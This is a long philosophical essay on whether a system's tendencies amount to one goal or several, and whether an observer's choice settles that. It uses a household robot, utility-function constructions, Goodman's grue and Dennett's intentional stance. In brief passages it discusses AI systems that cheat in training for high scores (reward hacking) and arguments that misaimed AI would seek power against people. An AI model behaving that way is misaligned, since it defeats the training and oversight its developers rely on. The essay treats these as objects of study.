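# Whether an agent has one goal or several, and whether the answer depends on the observer

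## The question: several tendencies, one goal or many

People explain and predict what animals, machines and other people do by attributing goals to them. They say that a cat is trying to catch a bird, or that a chess program is trying to win. But most systems do more than one kind of thing, so an observer can describe a system as having either one goal that all its behavior serves or several unrelated goals. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether one of these descriptions is ever the correct one, and about what would make it correct. Whether a system counts as having coherent goals depends on the answer.

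### A robot with three tendencies

Suppose a family has watched its household robot do three things besides its ordinary chores. It shuts the windows when it rains, turns off taps that someone has left running, and moves its charger away from the dog.

Each of these is a *tendency*, a regular way of responding to a kind of situation, which one can describe without saying what the response is for. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on how training shapes AI systems, gives the example of running one particular grabbing movement when a trash detector fires near the centre of the visual field. The essay describes a computation inside the machine, but one can describe the machine's outward behaviour in the same way, as a trigger and a movement, without mentioning tidiness.

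A *goal* is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that someone cites to explain and predict what a system does. A *grouping* sorts the robot's tendencies into sets and names one goal for each set. At least three groupings fit everything the family has seen. On the one-goal grouping, the robot's goal is to prevent damage, because rain ruins floors, overflowing sinks ruin ceilings, and dogs ruin chargers. On the two-goal grouping, its goals are to keep water in its place and to keep itself running. On the habits grouping, it has three unconnected habits, and no goal broader than "shut the windows when it rains" explains why it shuts the windows.

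A pipe under the sink starts to leak, and the same afternoon the dog starts chewing a lamp cable. The three observers, who agreed about every past episode, now disagree about what the robot will do. If its goal is to prevent damage, it should deal with both problems. If it has the two goals, it should deal with the leak and ignore the cable, since the lamp does nothing to keep the robot running. If it has only the three habits, it should ignore both, because a pipe is neither a window nor a tap and the lamp is not the charger.

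According to the 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, naming a system's goal usually means predicting how it will behave in circumstances nobody has yet tried. The essay compares two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically under the normal rules. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays well, but the program with the table loses to any half-competent opponent.

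New cases can also contradict every proposed grouping. If the robot rescued the lamp cable and ignored the leak, all three groupings would fail. Someone could then suggest a fourth, in which the robot had been keeping the dog away from electrical equipment all along and also had a couple of separate habits about water.

Inaction is also hard to interpret. If the robot ignores the cable, it may have no goal of preventing damage, or it may have one but not recognize that a chewed cable is damaged. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe desires, beliefs and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer predict the third. They think observers of animals can start from a fair guess about the drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and work back from actions to beliefs. With language models, the AI systems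 behind chatbots, both the desires and the beliefs are in doubt. The family is in much the same position with an unfamiliar robot. Showing it a chewed cable to see whether it reports a fault would help, but only if they can trust the report.

The robot's problem also arises in research on AI training. In reinforcement learning, a training process scores what a system does and strengthens whatever inside it led to high scores. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the trash-grabbing essay, considers systems that cheat in training whenever cheating pays. Such a system might have a single motive, getting high scores, or it might have what the essay calls a kludge, a patchwork of narrow aims such as hard-coding the answers to particular tests and flattering the user. The two may look the same in training but behave differently after release. A capable score-seeker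 has reason to find new routes to a high score when they open up, while a patchwork tuned to the training tasks would probably not produce competent strategies of an unfamiliar kind. This argument rests on a simplified model of selection that, as the essay acknowledges, leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives. It gives a reason to expect that the one-goal and habits descriptions will predict different behavior in AI systems, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

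### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

So far the family's only problem is that they have not seen enough. *Underdetermination* here means that the evidence so far fits several hypotheses, which further evidence, such as the leak and the cable, could separate. *Indeterminacy* means that several descriptions fit all possible evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses "underdetermination" for both, but distinguishes choices left open by present evidence from those left open by all possible evidence.

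To find out which of these the robot presents, we can suppose that the family doesn't have to wait to see what it does. They already have its *policy*, the complete rule for what a system would do given anything it might observe. It is written as a printout, with every possible run of sights and sounds on the left, including the leak and the cable, and the robot's next movement on the right. In this example, the robot mops up the leak and ignores the cable, and throughout the printout it deals only with stray water and threats to its own power supply.

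This refutes the two rivals to the two-goal grouping as they stood, but their supporters can revise them. One now proposes a single goal with two parts, a dry house with a charged robot in it. Another proposes a very long list of habits, if necessary one for each line of the printout. Both proposals fit the printout perfectly because their supporters wrote them after seeing it, and there are no new cases left to test them on. If one of the three descriptions is still the correct one, it can't be because it fits the robot's behavior better.

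The same difficulty arises in the tic-tac-toe essay. Someone could say that the program with the table does have a goal, which is to make the moves in the table. The essay calls this a "weird complicated goal". Its author would prefer not to count it, but admits to knowing no theoretical way to distinguish such goals from ordinary ones. So even an observer who cares only about prediction seems to need a rule about which goals count, and it is unclear where that rule would come from.

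Philosophers of language had this argument first. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit-part", since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains Quine's view that the translator could never tell which is right by observing what the speaker agrees and disagrees with. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that theories in every field go beyond their evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is worse off than physics, because even a complete theory of the physical world would not determine which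 translation is right, and there are no further facts that could.

Quine's reply depends heavily on which physical facts are relevant. For translation he counted only the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour. The robot's equivalent is the printout, which omits the circuits that produce the movements and the design or training that put those circuits there. One can therefore grant that behaviour never settles the grouping and still hold that it is not indeterminate, because the circuits or their history settle it. Anyone who thinks there is no fact about the grouping also has to argue that circuits and history do not settle it.

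Indeterminacy can also be partial. In a footnote about beliefs, Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and realises that the keycard is at home. They suggest that there may be no "ground truth" about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, yet "at home" is right and "on the train" is wrong. The same could be true of goals. The printout rules out the damage-preventing robot for good, even if it leaves some choice among the remaining descriptions.

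### Whether, how many, and in conflict

People who ask whether a system "really has a goal" may be asking whether it has goals at all, how many it has, or whether they conflict.

The habits grouping raises doubt about whether the robot has goals at all. One could say that it has three tiny goals, or that it has none and merely reacts, as the program with the table does. A common way to handle this doubt is to take the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to see whether the predictions are any good. Even if they are, the number of goals is still open, since an observer can treat the robot as having one goal, preventing damage, or two, one concerning water and the other its battery.

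How many goals one counts depends on *granularity*, or how finely one specifies a goal. "Keep water in its place" splits into keeping rain out and keeping sinks from overflowing, and each of those can be split again by room. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a tennis player, whose goal could be to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in less than a certain time. A number of goals therefore means little without a stated granularity. Much of the dispute is about whether the system itself ever determines how finely to count.

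Conflict is also a separate matter. The robot's two goals are compatible as long as rain and the dog turn up at different times, but they conflict when the rain starts just as the dog reaches the charger and the robot can deal with only one of them. A robot with the single goal of preventing damage faces the same problem, since a soaked floor and a broken charger are both damage. Either robot needs some way to rank the outcomes. A *utility function* does this by assigning numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories, with higher numbers for those the system prefers. If saving the floor counts for ten and saving the charger for four, the robot goes to the window, whether the family calls this one goal or two.

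*Coherence* is the degree to which a system's tendencies serve one consistent set of ends. That set can include several goals, so having more than one does not by itself make a system incoherent. A robot that always prioritizes the floor over the charger is in this respect more coherent than one whose only supposed goal is to prevent damage but that goes to the window one day and to the charger the next under otherwise identical circumstances.

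### Why the number of goals matters, and four views of what fixes it

The number of goals an agent has may matter a good deal for advanced AI. The general reason, given in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), is that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems improve, because a system with the wrong aims may find it useful to behave well. A more specific reason is that some arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous are easiest to state for a system with exactly one goal. These arguments start from a goal that the system's designers have specified slightly wrongly and conclude that the system would work against people to achieve it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called the single, coherent goal a hidden assumption of the pessimists. *On the adolescence of technology*, a reply to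 Amodei, denies that they assume it, arguing that power is as useful for a set of complex goals as for one narrow goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) likewise concludes that systems that run on competing rules of thumb could still seek power.

Views differ on what, if anything, makes one grouping of a system's tendencies into goals correct. Call a grouping *privileged* if it is correct whatever the observer's interests and vocabulary. On the observer view, no grouping is privileged, and whether a system has one goal or several depends on how somebody chooses to sort its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard defend a related but broader view, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On the prediction view, which draws on Dennett, the right grouping is the one that best predicts what the system will do. On the trade-off view, several ends make up one goal when the system trades them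 off consistently, so that a single utility function represents all its choices. On the causal view, the right grouping follows whatever produced the tendencies, either the mechanisms now at work inside the system or its history of design, training or evolution.

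## The view that the observer decides the grouping

On the observer view, the family's descriptions of the robot differ in the way that "a dozen eggs" and "two half-dozens" differ. The family could agree about every movement the robot will ever make and still disagree about whether it has one goal, two or three, and nothing about the robot would make any of them right. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

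1. A system's behavior is a map from inputs to outputs. For the robot, this map is the printout.
2. An observer can group any such map in many ways, all of which fit it.
3. Different groupings yield different numbers of goals.
4. No criterion for choosing among the groupings is independent of the observer.
5. So there is no observer-free fact about whether the system's goals form one.

Most of the formal results that people cite for this view support premise 2. Premise 4 is the one that the rival views deny, and it is much harder to support.

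### One utility function for any behavior

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that turns any policy whatever into the pursuit of a single end. (Shah, who also wrote the tic-tac-toe essay, notes that others had given the recipe before.) Take a history *h*, meaning everything that has happened so far, and an action *a*. Then let

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

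A system that follows the policy earns one point at every step, and a system that ever deviates from it earns fewer. So when the robot mops up the leak and ignores the lamp cable, it maximizes *U*. If it had rescued the cable and ignored the leak, a different *U*, built in the same way, would have fitted its behavior just as well.

Under the same recipe, even systems that hardly anyone would credit with a purpose perfectly maximize something. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose every response was drawn at random.

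Shah was writing about AI risk. Theorems about rational choice suggest that a very capable AI will look like an expected-utility maximizer, a system that picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Shah rejected the inference some people had drawn from this, that such an AI must be pursuing goals in the ordinary, worrying sense, because one can describe anything at all as a maximizer. A defender of the observer view can use the same construction to argue that having a utility function can't be what unites several goals into one, since even the twitching robot has a utility function.

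One could object that the function shouldn't be allowed to score whole histories, action by action. Restricting it to snapshots of the world at a moment may be sensible, but somebody has to impose that restriction. Shah agrees that it makes the theorems more interesting, but adds that functions over snapshots can't capture everything people care about. For instance, a function over snapshots of the house gives the same score whether the robot shut the window or the wind did.

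In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer from a system's behavior what rewards it is pursuing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points to an early result in that field, which showed that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, since every action is then equally good. Researchers get informative answers only when they add a principle of their own, such as a preference for simple rewards.

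### Adding goals together and splitting them again

Shah's recipe might seem to show that every system has exactly one goal. But the single function also breaks up into as many pieces as one likes. Suppose the robot pursues different ends in different contexts. Write *U_c* for the utility function that describes it in context *c*, and 1[*c*] for a switch that equals 1 in that context and 0 in all others. Then

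*U* = Σ 1[*c*] · *U_c*, summed over all contexts *c*,

is one function that covers every context. For the robot, the contexts might be rain, a running tap and the dog near the charger. When it rains, only the first switch is on, and *U* is simply the function for windows. The family member who believes in three habits can point to the three terms on the right, and the one who believes in a single goal can point to the *U* on the left.

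An observer can also split the terms further. Rain falls either by day or by night, so the term for rain is the sum of two smaller terms. Splitting it gives *U* four terms without changing any of its values, and the observer could continue until every line of the printout had its own term. The number of terms therefore depends on how someone writes the formula.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals with language. An active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in grammar but mean the same thing. Similarly, doubling all of a system's utilities, or adding five to each, changes the numbers but not the system's preferences. Abel and Ho conclude that two utility functions can mean the same thing when they express the same preference ordering. On this comparison, the number of terms in a utility function is part of a goal's grammar.

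But rain and the dog can arrive together. Two switches are then on, and *U* ranks the robot's options by adding two scores. The separate goals didn't fix how large one score should be relative to the other, so adding them settles something those goals left open. An example from Abel and Ho shows why the combination matters. A rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Someone who averages the rat's two routes might predict that it will walk straight to the big cheese. Someone who first combines the goals will predict a longer route that collects all three.

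A second difficulty arises if the robot can influence which context it is in. Suppose the function for taps awards points each time the robot turns one off. A robot that maximized the sum of the functions would have a reason to turn taps on so that it could turn them off again, but the family's robot doesn't do this. The sum therefore misdescribes the family's robot, even though each function may describe it well in its own context.

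The defender can fix both problems by building every *U_c* from Shah's recipe and treating rain-plus-dog as a separate context. The robot then earns one point per step wherever it is, so it has no reason to prefer one context to another. This restores the perfect fit, but only because the defender has copied the answers from the printout. Such a fit is enough for Premise 2, but it may not be enough for the conclusion.

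### Counting groupings, and the ugly duckling

Even if everyone agrees on what the tendencies are, there are many ways to sort them. Three tendencies allow five groupings: all together, all separate, or any one alone with the other two paired. The family has considered three of these. In one of the remaining two, the robot keeps out intruders (rain and the dog) and separately saves water. In the other, it looks after the household's water and electricity and separately keeps the rooms warm. Ten tendencies allow 115,975 groupings, and people can still name different goals for the same set. Windows and taps might belong together because the robot keeps water in its place, or because it keeps the floors dry.

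Most of those 115,975 groupings would seem silly to anybody. The obvious reason to put taps with windows is that the two tendencies are alike, since both involve water. But the theorem of the ugly duckling, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved and named in the 1960s, casts doubt on this reason. Together with some natural assumptions, it implies that an ugly duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other.

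The robot's three tendencies are enough to show how this works. If predicates true of exactly the same things count as one, there are 2³ = 8 predicates: one true of none of the tendencies, three true of a single tendency, three true of a pair, and one true of all three. "Involves water" is the predicate true of the tendencies concerning windows and taps. "Concerns a tap or a charger" is also one of the eight, though English has no short word for it.

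Windows and taps share two of the eight predicates, the one true of only that pair and the one true of all three tendencies. Each of the other two pairs also shares two. Two more predicates are true of windows but not taps, and another two are true of taps but not windows. If resemblance is the proportion of these predicates that a pair shares, it is 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or one third, for every pair. For *n* items, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates and the proportion is still one third. So "involves water" makes windows and taps more alike than taps and the charger only if it has more weight than "concerns a tap or a charger".

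Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls this result "barely believable" and looks for the faulty assumption behind it. One candidate is the assumption that every predicate picks out a genuine property. But a theory can also admit too few properties. David Armstrong's influential theory allows properties formed with "and" but none formed with "or", and Blumson argues that it leaves each thing with only one property. Different things would then share no properties, so they would all resemble each other to degree zero.

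Blumson prefers to give up the assumption that resemblance depends only on the number of shared properties, and to give some properties more weight than others. Philosophers disagree about what the weights reflect. For David Lewis, they reflect how natural a property is, whoever is looking, while for Nelson Goodman they reflect how important it is to somebody. Blumson develops the mathematics of weights without choosing between these views, but the dispute about the robot is about which one is right. There could be a privileged grouping if "involves water" has more weight because of how the world is, but not if it has more weight because families worry about floods.

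If anything supplies the natural properties, it should be physics, and the ones Lewis lists from physics are things like charge, mass and spin. Blumson points out that everyday objects don't typically resemble each other in those respects. The same goes for shutting windows and turning off taps.

Another idea is to give more weight to predicates that can be stated briefly. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats each predicate as a computer program that picks out a set of objects, and gives shorter programs more weight. A parameter borrowed from physics, temperature, controls how much length matters. At low temperatures only the shortest program counts, and some pairs of objects are more similar than others. As the temperature rises, the programs count more equally, and in the limit Watanabe's result holds again.

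This does show that the theorem depends on equal weights. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Imafuku fixes that language at the start by choosing a universal computer. Changing the computer changes lengths by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long descriptions but could easily matter for a description of three household tendencies.

### "Grue" and the choice of language

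Goodman's invented word "grue" is the best-known example of dependence on language. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. Yet someone who expects all emeralds to be green and someone who expects them all to be grue disagree about the color of an emerald first dug up in 2100.

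Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date. He added the word "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before 2100 and green otherwise. People who grew up with these two words would find "green" contrived, because they would have to define it as "grue if observed before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

One can do the same with goals. Let "splarge" mean anything that is either stray water or a threat to the robot's power supply. In a language that has this word, the robot on the printout has one short goal, to deal with splarge. English speakers need an "or" to state the same goal, so they tend to hear two. People who had words for splarge and power threats but not for stray water would have to call stray water "splarge that is not a power threat", assuming that no stray water threatens the power supply. So counting the "or"s in a description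 is no better for counting goals than counting the terms in a sum.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, brought "grue" and the ugly duckling under one general theorem about dependence on language. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, draws a stronger lesson from a similar result. Suppose some evidence favors one hypothesis over another without proving or refuting either. Titelbaum shows how to construct a language, at least as expressive as the original, in which swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. A rule that treated all properties alike could therefore favor neither hypothesis. If evidence does favor one, something must have privileged certain properties before the evidence came in.

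Lewis's followers would answer that nature has done so. Titelbaum asks how anyone could find out which properties nature has privileged. No observation entails a list of them, so we would have to argue that the evidence favors one list over another, and we would already need a list to do that. This is the best argument I know of for premise 4 that doesn't mention goals.

Even so, the argument is about what people can find out. Titelbaum grants that natural properties may exist, and considers the view that evidence objectively favors some hypotheses although nobody can ever tell when. That view is consistent, though Titelbaum would rather give up the idea of objective favoring in such cases. A privileged grouping could likewise exist without anyone being able to identify it, but premise 4 rules out that possibility.

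### Granularity and reference frames

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a related conclusion by asking what a goal is. They imagine a mouse in a grid that heads for some cheese. Its goal could be to get this piece or any piece, to eat the cheese now or claim it for later, or to have all of it or only the protein. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a system directed at a state described by *n* propositions from one directed at a state described by those propositions and one more. The same problem arises when one replaces a proposition with another that it implies. For example, if the goal is to obtain cheese, would legal ownership of the cheese satisfy it?

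Proponents of this view therefore deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

But many of their questions have experimental answers, and some practically describe the experiment. An experimenter can replace the cheese with another piece and see whether the mouse still runs after it, or offer cheese that the mouse can eat only later. These are cases of underdetermination. Experiments can show whether a goal includes an extra proposition unless that proposition is true in every situation the mouse could meet, as with "eat cheese" and "eat cheese in a world with gravity". That difference is harmless. Experiments on behavior also can't distinguish one goal with two parts from two goals, and this is the distinction in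 dispute.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is also milder than the observer view. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. And a person can doubt that something can be measured objectively but still accept that there is a fact about it.

Abel and colleagues apply a similar argument to agency as a whole. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to pursue them. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. Besides the boundary, an observer has to choose which variables to include in a causal model, and that choice can determine whether the model shows a source of action.

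For goals, their example is a broken thermostat that sets the temperature to 20 degrees whatever happens. One can say that this is its goal, just as one can say that a rock's goal is to convince everybody that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a principle for telling them from meaningful ones. Adaptation also depends on what one counts as a change. The robot does different things on different lines of its printout, but the printout itself never changes, so the robot adapts if any change in output counts but not if only a change of policy counts.

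Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary, but their examples show only that a choice is necessary. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that Dennett's view could be formalized as a principle of choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. If some such principle is right, the choice isn't arbitrary. They also don't formally define a frame or prove that agency depends on one. The comparison with physics suggests a limit to the dependence, because a train's speed depends on the frame of reference but whether two trains collide does not. Abel and colleagues don't rule out that some facts about goals also hold in every reasonable frame.

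*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) objects that this account makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. Abel and colleagues could agree, since that is close to what they set out to show. The objection needs an independent reason to think that agency is objective.

Kagan and colleagues have a reason to look beyond behavior, since systems with the same outward behavior can work very differently inside. They propose that an agent must at least be able to change, through its own activity, the way it transforms its inputs. This is a condition on mechanisms, but applying it still takes judgment. They put classical on/off thermostats in the lowest class, which has no memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in the class above. There may be a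 good engineering reason for this, because many thermostats let the temperature drift a little before they switch, so their response depends on whether the heating is already on. But someone has to decide how much of this detail to describe before applying the test. The condition also covers only whether a system could be an agent, not how many goals it has.

### What the premises establish

Premise 2 conflates underdetermination with indeterminacy. Once someone attaches goals to the 115,975 groupings of ten tendencies, many of them will imply false predictions about leaks or lamp cables. Likewise, the first emerald of 2100 will distinguish green from grue. In these cases, observers disagree because they haven't seen enough. Only the 0/1 function and the splitting of sums still apply once observers have seen the whole printout, so only they support indeterminacy. They show that a policy doesn't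 fix the number of goals.

As with Quine's argument about translation, the conclusion follows only if circuits and history don't settle the matter either, and premise 1 leaves them out. A list of the fruit that a shopper brought home doesn't show whether the shopper paid for eight pieces at once or one at a time, yet the way the shopper paid seems a good reason to count one purchase or eight. The robot's circuits might likewise give a reason to count one goal or several. A defender can correctly reply that a record of the circuits is only a longer printout, with the robot's internal states added, and that observers can sort it in just as many ways. But people who think that causes fix the grouping accept that other groupings are possible and deny only that they are as good, so the reply still depends on premise 4.

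The fact that many groupings fit doesn't show that none is better. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Laudan accuses Quine of a similar mistake about scientific theories, moving from the claim that every theory has at least one rival with equally good support to the claim that all its rivals have equally good support. Laudan calls the second claim the egalitarian thesis. Defending it would require examining the rules that scientists use for choosing between theories and showing that they never settle the choice. In Laudan's view, Quine examined only one rule, rejecting theories with known counterexamples. The case for premise 4 has the same gap if it rests on Shah's function. The function shows that we can't choose between groupings by their fit with the policy, but it doesn't rule out choosing by other criteria, such as simplicity or successful prediction.

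Laudan also discusses Quine's suggestion that one can always save a claim by changing what its words mean. Someone could keep asserting that there are brick houses on Elm Street by using "Elm Street" to mean Oak Street. Laudan replies that this person has given up the original claim while keeping its words. The same is true of a family member who insists that the robot's one goal is to prevent damage, but now says "damage" covers only stray water and threats to the robot's power. The original claim was false because it wrongly implied that the robot would rescue the lamp cable.

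The best reply for a defender of this view is to grant that some groupings are better than others and ask who they are better for. An insurer wants to know which kinds of damage the robot prevents. A technician who has to repair it may want to separate water from power. Each has a standard that makes one grouping better, and neither standard outranks the other.

This is a fair reply, but it leaves the observer less free to choose a grouping than the argument implied. A list with one goal for every line of the printout is useless to the insurer, the technician and anybody else who can't memorize the printout. If every human observer has reason to rank a grouping last, observers are choosing only among the higher-ranked ones. The defender can still point out that this agreement may reflect the limits of human memory. A privileged grouping would have to be correct even for an observer without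 those limits.

The view is also awkward when applied to observers themselves. If their interests decide how many goals the robot has, then by the same argument, how many interests they have depends on whoever is observing them. A defender might reply that this is no worse than translation, since people can translate a foreign language without first having someone translate their own. That seems right in practice, but the observer's interests still can't serve as a fixed point for settling the robot's goals.

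A more general worry is that the argument proves too much, because Watanabe's theorem applies to ducks, diseases and lumps of metal as much as to goals. If it showed that there is no fact about how to group the robot's tendencies, it would also show that there is no fact about whether two samples of gold belong together more than either belongs with a sample of lead. Most people would reject the argument rather than accept that conclusion.

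Some defenders will say, in Goodman's spirit, that all classification depends on what the people doing it find important. This is consistent, but it makes the observer view no longer striking. The observer would decide how many goals a robot has only in the sense that chemists decide how to classify metals, and people don't distrust chemistry for that reason.

Others will say that samples of gold share an atomic number, and that their density, melting point and chemical reactions go along with it, whereas nothing comparable unites a set of tendencies. This distinguishes goals from metals again, but the argument no longer relies on the theorem. Whether anything unites the robot's tendencies is an empirical question. One could test whether an observer who groups windows with taps predicts what the robot does about a leak better than one who doesn't, or whether the same circuit drives both tendencies.

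## The view that the best prediction fixes the grouping

The prediction view ranks groupings by how well they predict what the system will do. It draws on Dennett, who wrote mostly about whether a system has beliefs and desires at all and less about how many it has.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts using its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will do what its makers designed it to do. People take this stance when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Then one predicts it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

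Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. His basic rule for beliefs is to attribute to the system the truths that are relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. For desires, one starts with a standard list for people (survival, food, comfort and so on) and adds whatever the system believes is a good means to those ends. One first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate if it falls short.

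Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He therefore thinks that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, unlike whether someone has style, but that an observer can detect a belief only by using the strategy and seeing how well it predicts.

Ten years earlier, Dennett had sounded closer to the observer view. *Intentional Systems* (1971) states that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. One could object that better predictors might have no use for beliefs and desires. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can predict the closing price of the Dow Jones from the motions of subatomic particles, without ever needing to suppose that a broker wants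 anything. He argues that they would still miss a pattern in human behavior.

### Real patterns and the number of goals

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what it takes for a pattern to exist, using a set of small pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed the same five black bars in every picture and then added different amounts of random noise. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A clean picture also has a much shorter description, "ten rows of ninety dots, ten black, then ten white, and so on". If nine dots are wrong, listing their positions adds ten bits each, and the total is still far below 900. With enough noise, the list of wrong dots gets so long that the description is no shorter than 900 bits.

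On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of them, even if no one ever finds that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice existing patterns that people miss.

The family's printout corresponds to the full list of dots. "It deals with stray water and threats to its own power" replaces a great many lines, so the two-goal grouping describes a real pattern. "It prevents damage" also describes one, even though someone who uses it has to list exceptions such as the lamp cable. A list of habits with one entry for each line is as long as the printout, so it fails the test. The test therefore excludes the most extreme grouping and admits at least two of the others.

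Dennett accepts that two observers may rightly use different patterns on the same data, one of them simpler and more often wrong. This could happen with the robot. Suppose "prevents damage" takes 30 bits to state and is wrong in one episode out of ten, and recording each exception takes 8 bits. Suppose also that the two-goal grouping takes 60 bits and is never wrong. For a house-sitter who will see 20 episodes, the damage grouping needs 30 + 2 × 8 = 46 bits, so it is the shorter description. For the family, who will see 100 episodes, it needs 30 + 10 × 8 = 110 bits, so the two-goal grouping is shorter.

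The observer view is partly right on this account, because the best grouping depends on how much an observer needs to predict and how serious mistakes would be. But an observer can't make a grouping good just by declaring it so. The house-sitter's grouping is wrong one time in ten whoever uses it, and the family would be mistaken to think it suited them better. Anyone who needs many predictions has a reason, apart from taste, to prefer the two-goal grouping to the damage grouping.

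The account is less helpful when two groupings make exactly the same predictions, as "one goal with two parts" and "two separate goals" do. Both descriptions are far shorter than the printout, and neither is ever wrong. This probably wouldn't trouble Dennett. In *True Believers* he doubts that anyone could devise an agreed method for counting beliefs, and he suggests that language makes desires look more definite than they are. A customer who orders baked beans and is asked "How many?" has to name a number, even though they wanted no particular number.

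### Formal versions of the stance

An early attempt to make the stance precise is that of Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. Let *M_d* be the probability that the device explanations, averaged together, give to the observed behavior, and *M_g* the corresponding figure for the agent explanations. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

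P(agent | behavior) = *M_g* / (*M_g* + *M_d*).

A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing its mechanism ("heat when it is cold") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the room near 20 degrees"). A Go-playing program is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by the huge list of numbers inside it.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with four colored balloons. They report the negative logarithm of each probability, in nats, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation scored 18.0 and the agent explanation 37.5. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the device explanation scored 18.2 and the agent explanation 11.3.

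Another of their trials was in effect a test of how many goals the triangle had. The triangle set off toward the magenta balloon, but turned around before reaching it and went to the green one. An agent model with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device model at 64.5. A model that allowed the goal to change along the way scored 30.3, even though its formula includes a penalty for changing goals, about 4.4 nats for a change at step 20. This predictive test could have favored a single goal, but it favored two in succession.

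However, the verdict depends on which candidate goals are considered. Orseau and colleagues allowed four goals, one per balloon. Had they included "head for magenta, then turn back for green", a model with one fixed goal could have explained the path too. Excluding that goal as contrived would require a judgment about goals that the path itself doesn't support.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider every possible candidate in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They pair a system's whole policy with what they call a teleo-environment, an imagined world in which a "success" may occur at any step. This world represents the system's supposed beliefs, so it need not resemble the real one. If no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that world, an observer can consistently treat the system as having that goal and those beliefs.

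Every policy passes this test for some teleo-environment. If a policy is deterministic, one can always imagine a world where every departure from it makes success impossible. This is close to the 0/1 construction. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. A random policy can't be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it.

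The same work shows that requiring these readings to hold up over time doesn't help eliminate any of them. If a reading fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit after anything that happens next. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system also has to reason as though it had not yet succeeded, because if it already has, its next move no longer matters. This kind of consistency can fail only when the system has limited capacities, such as a poor memory.

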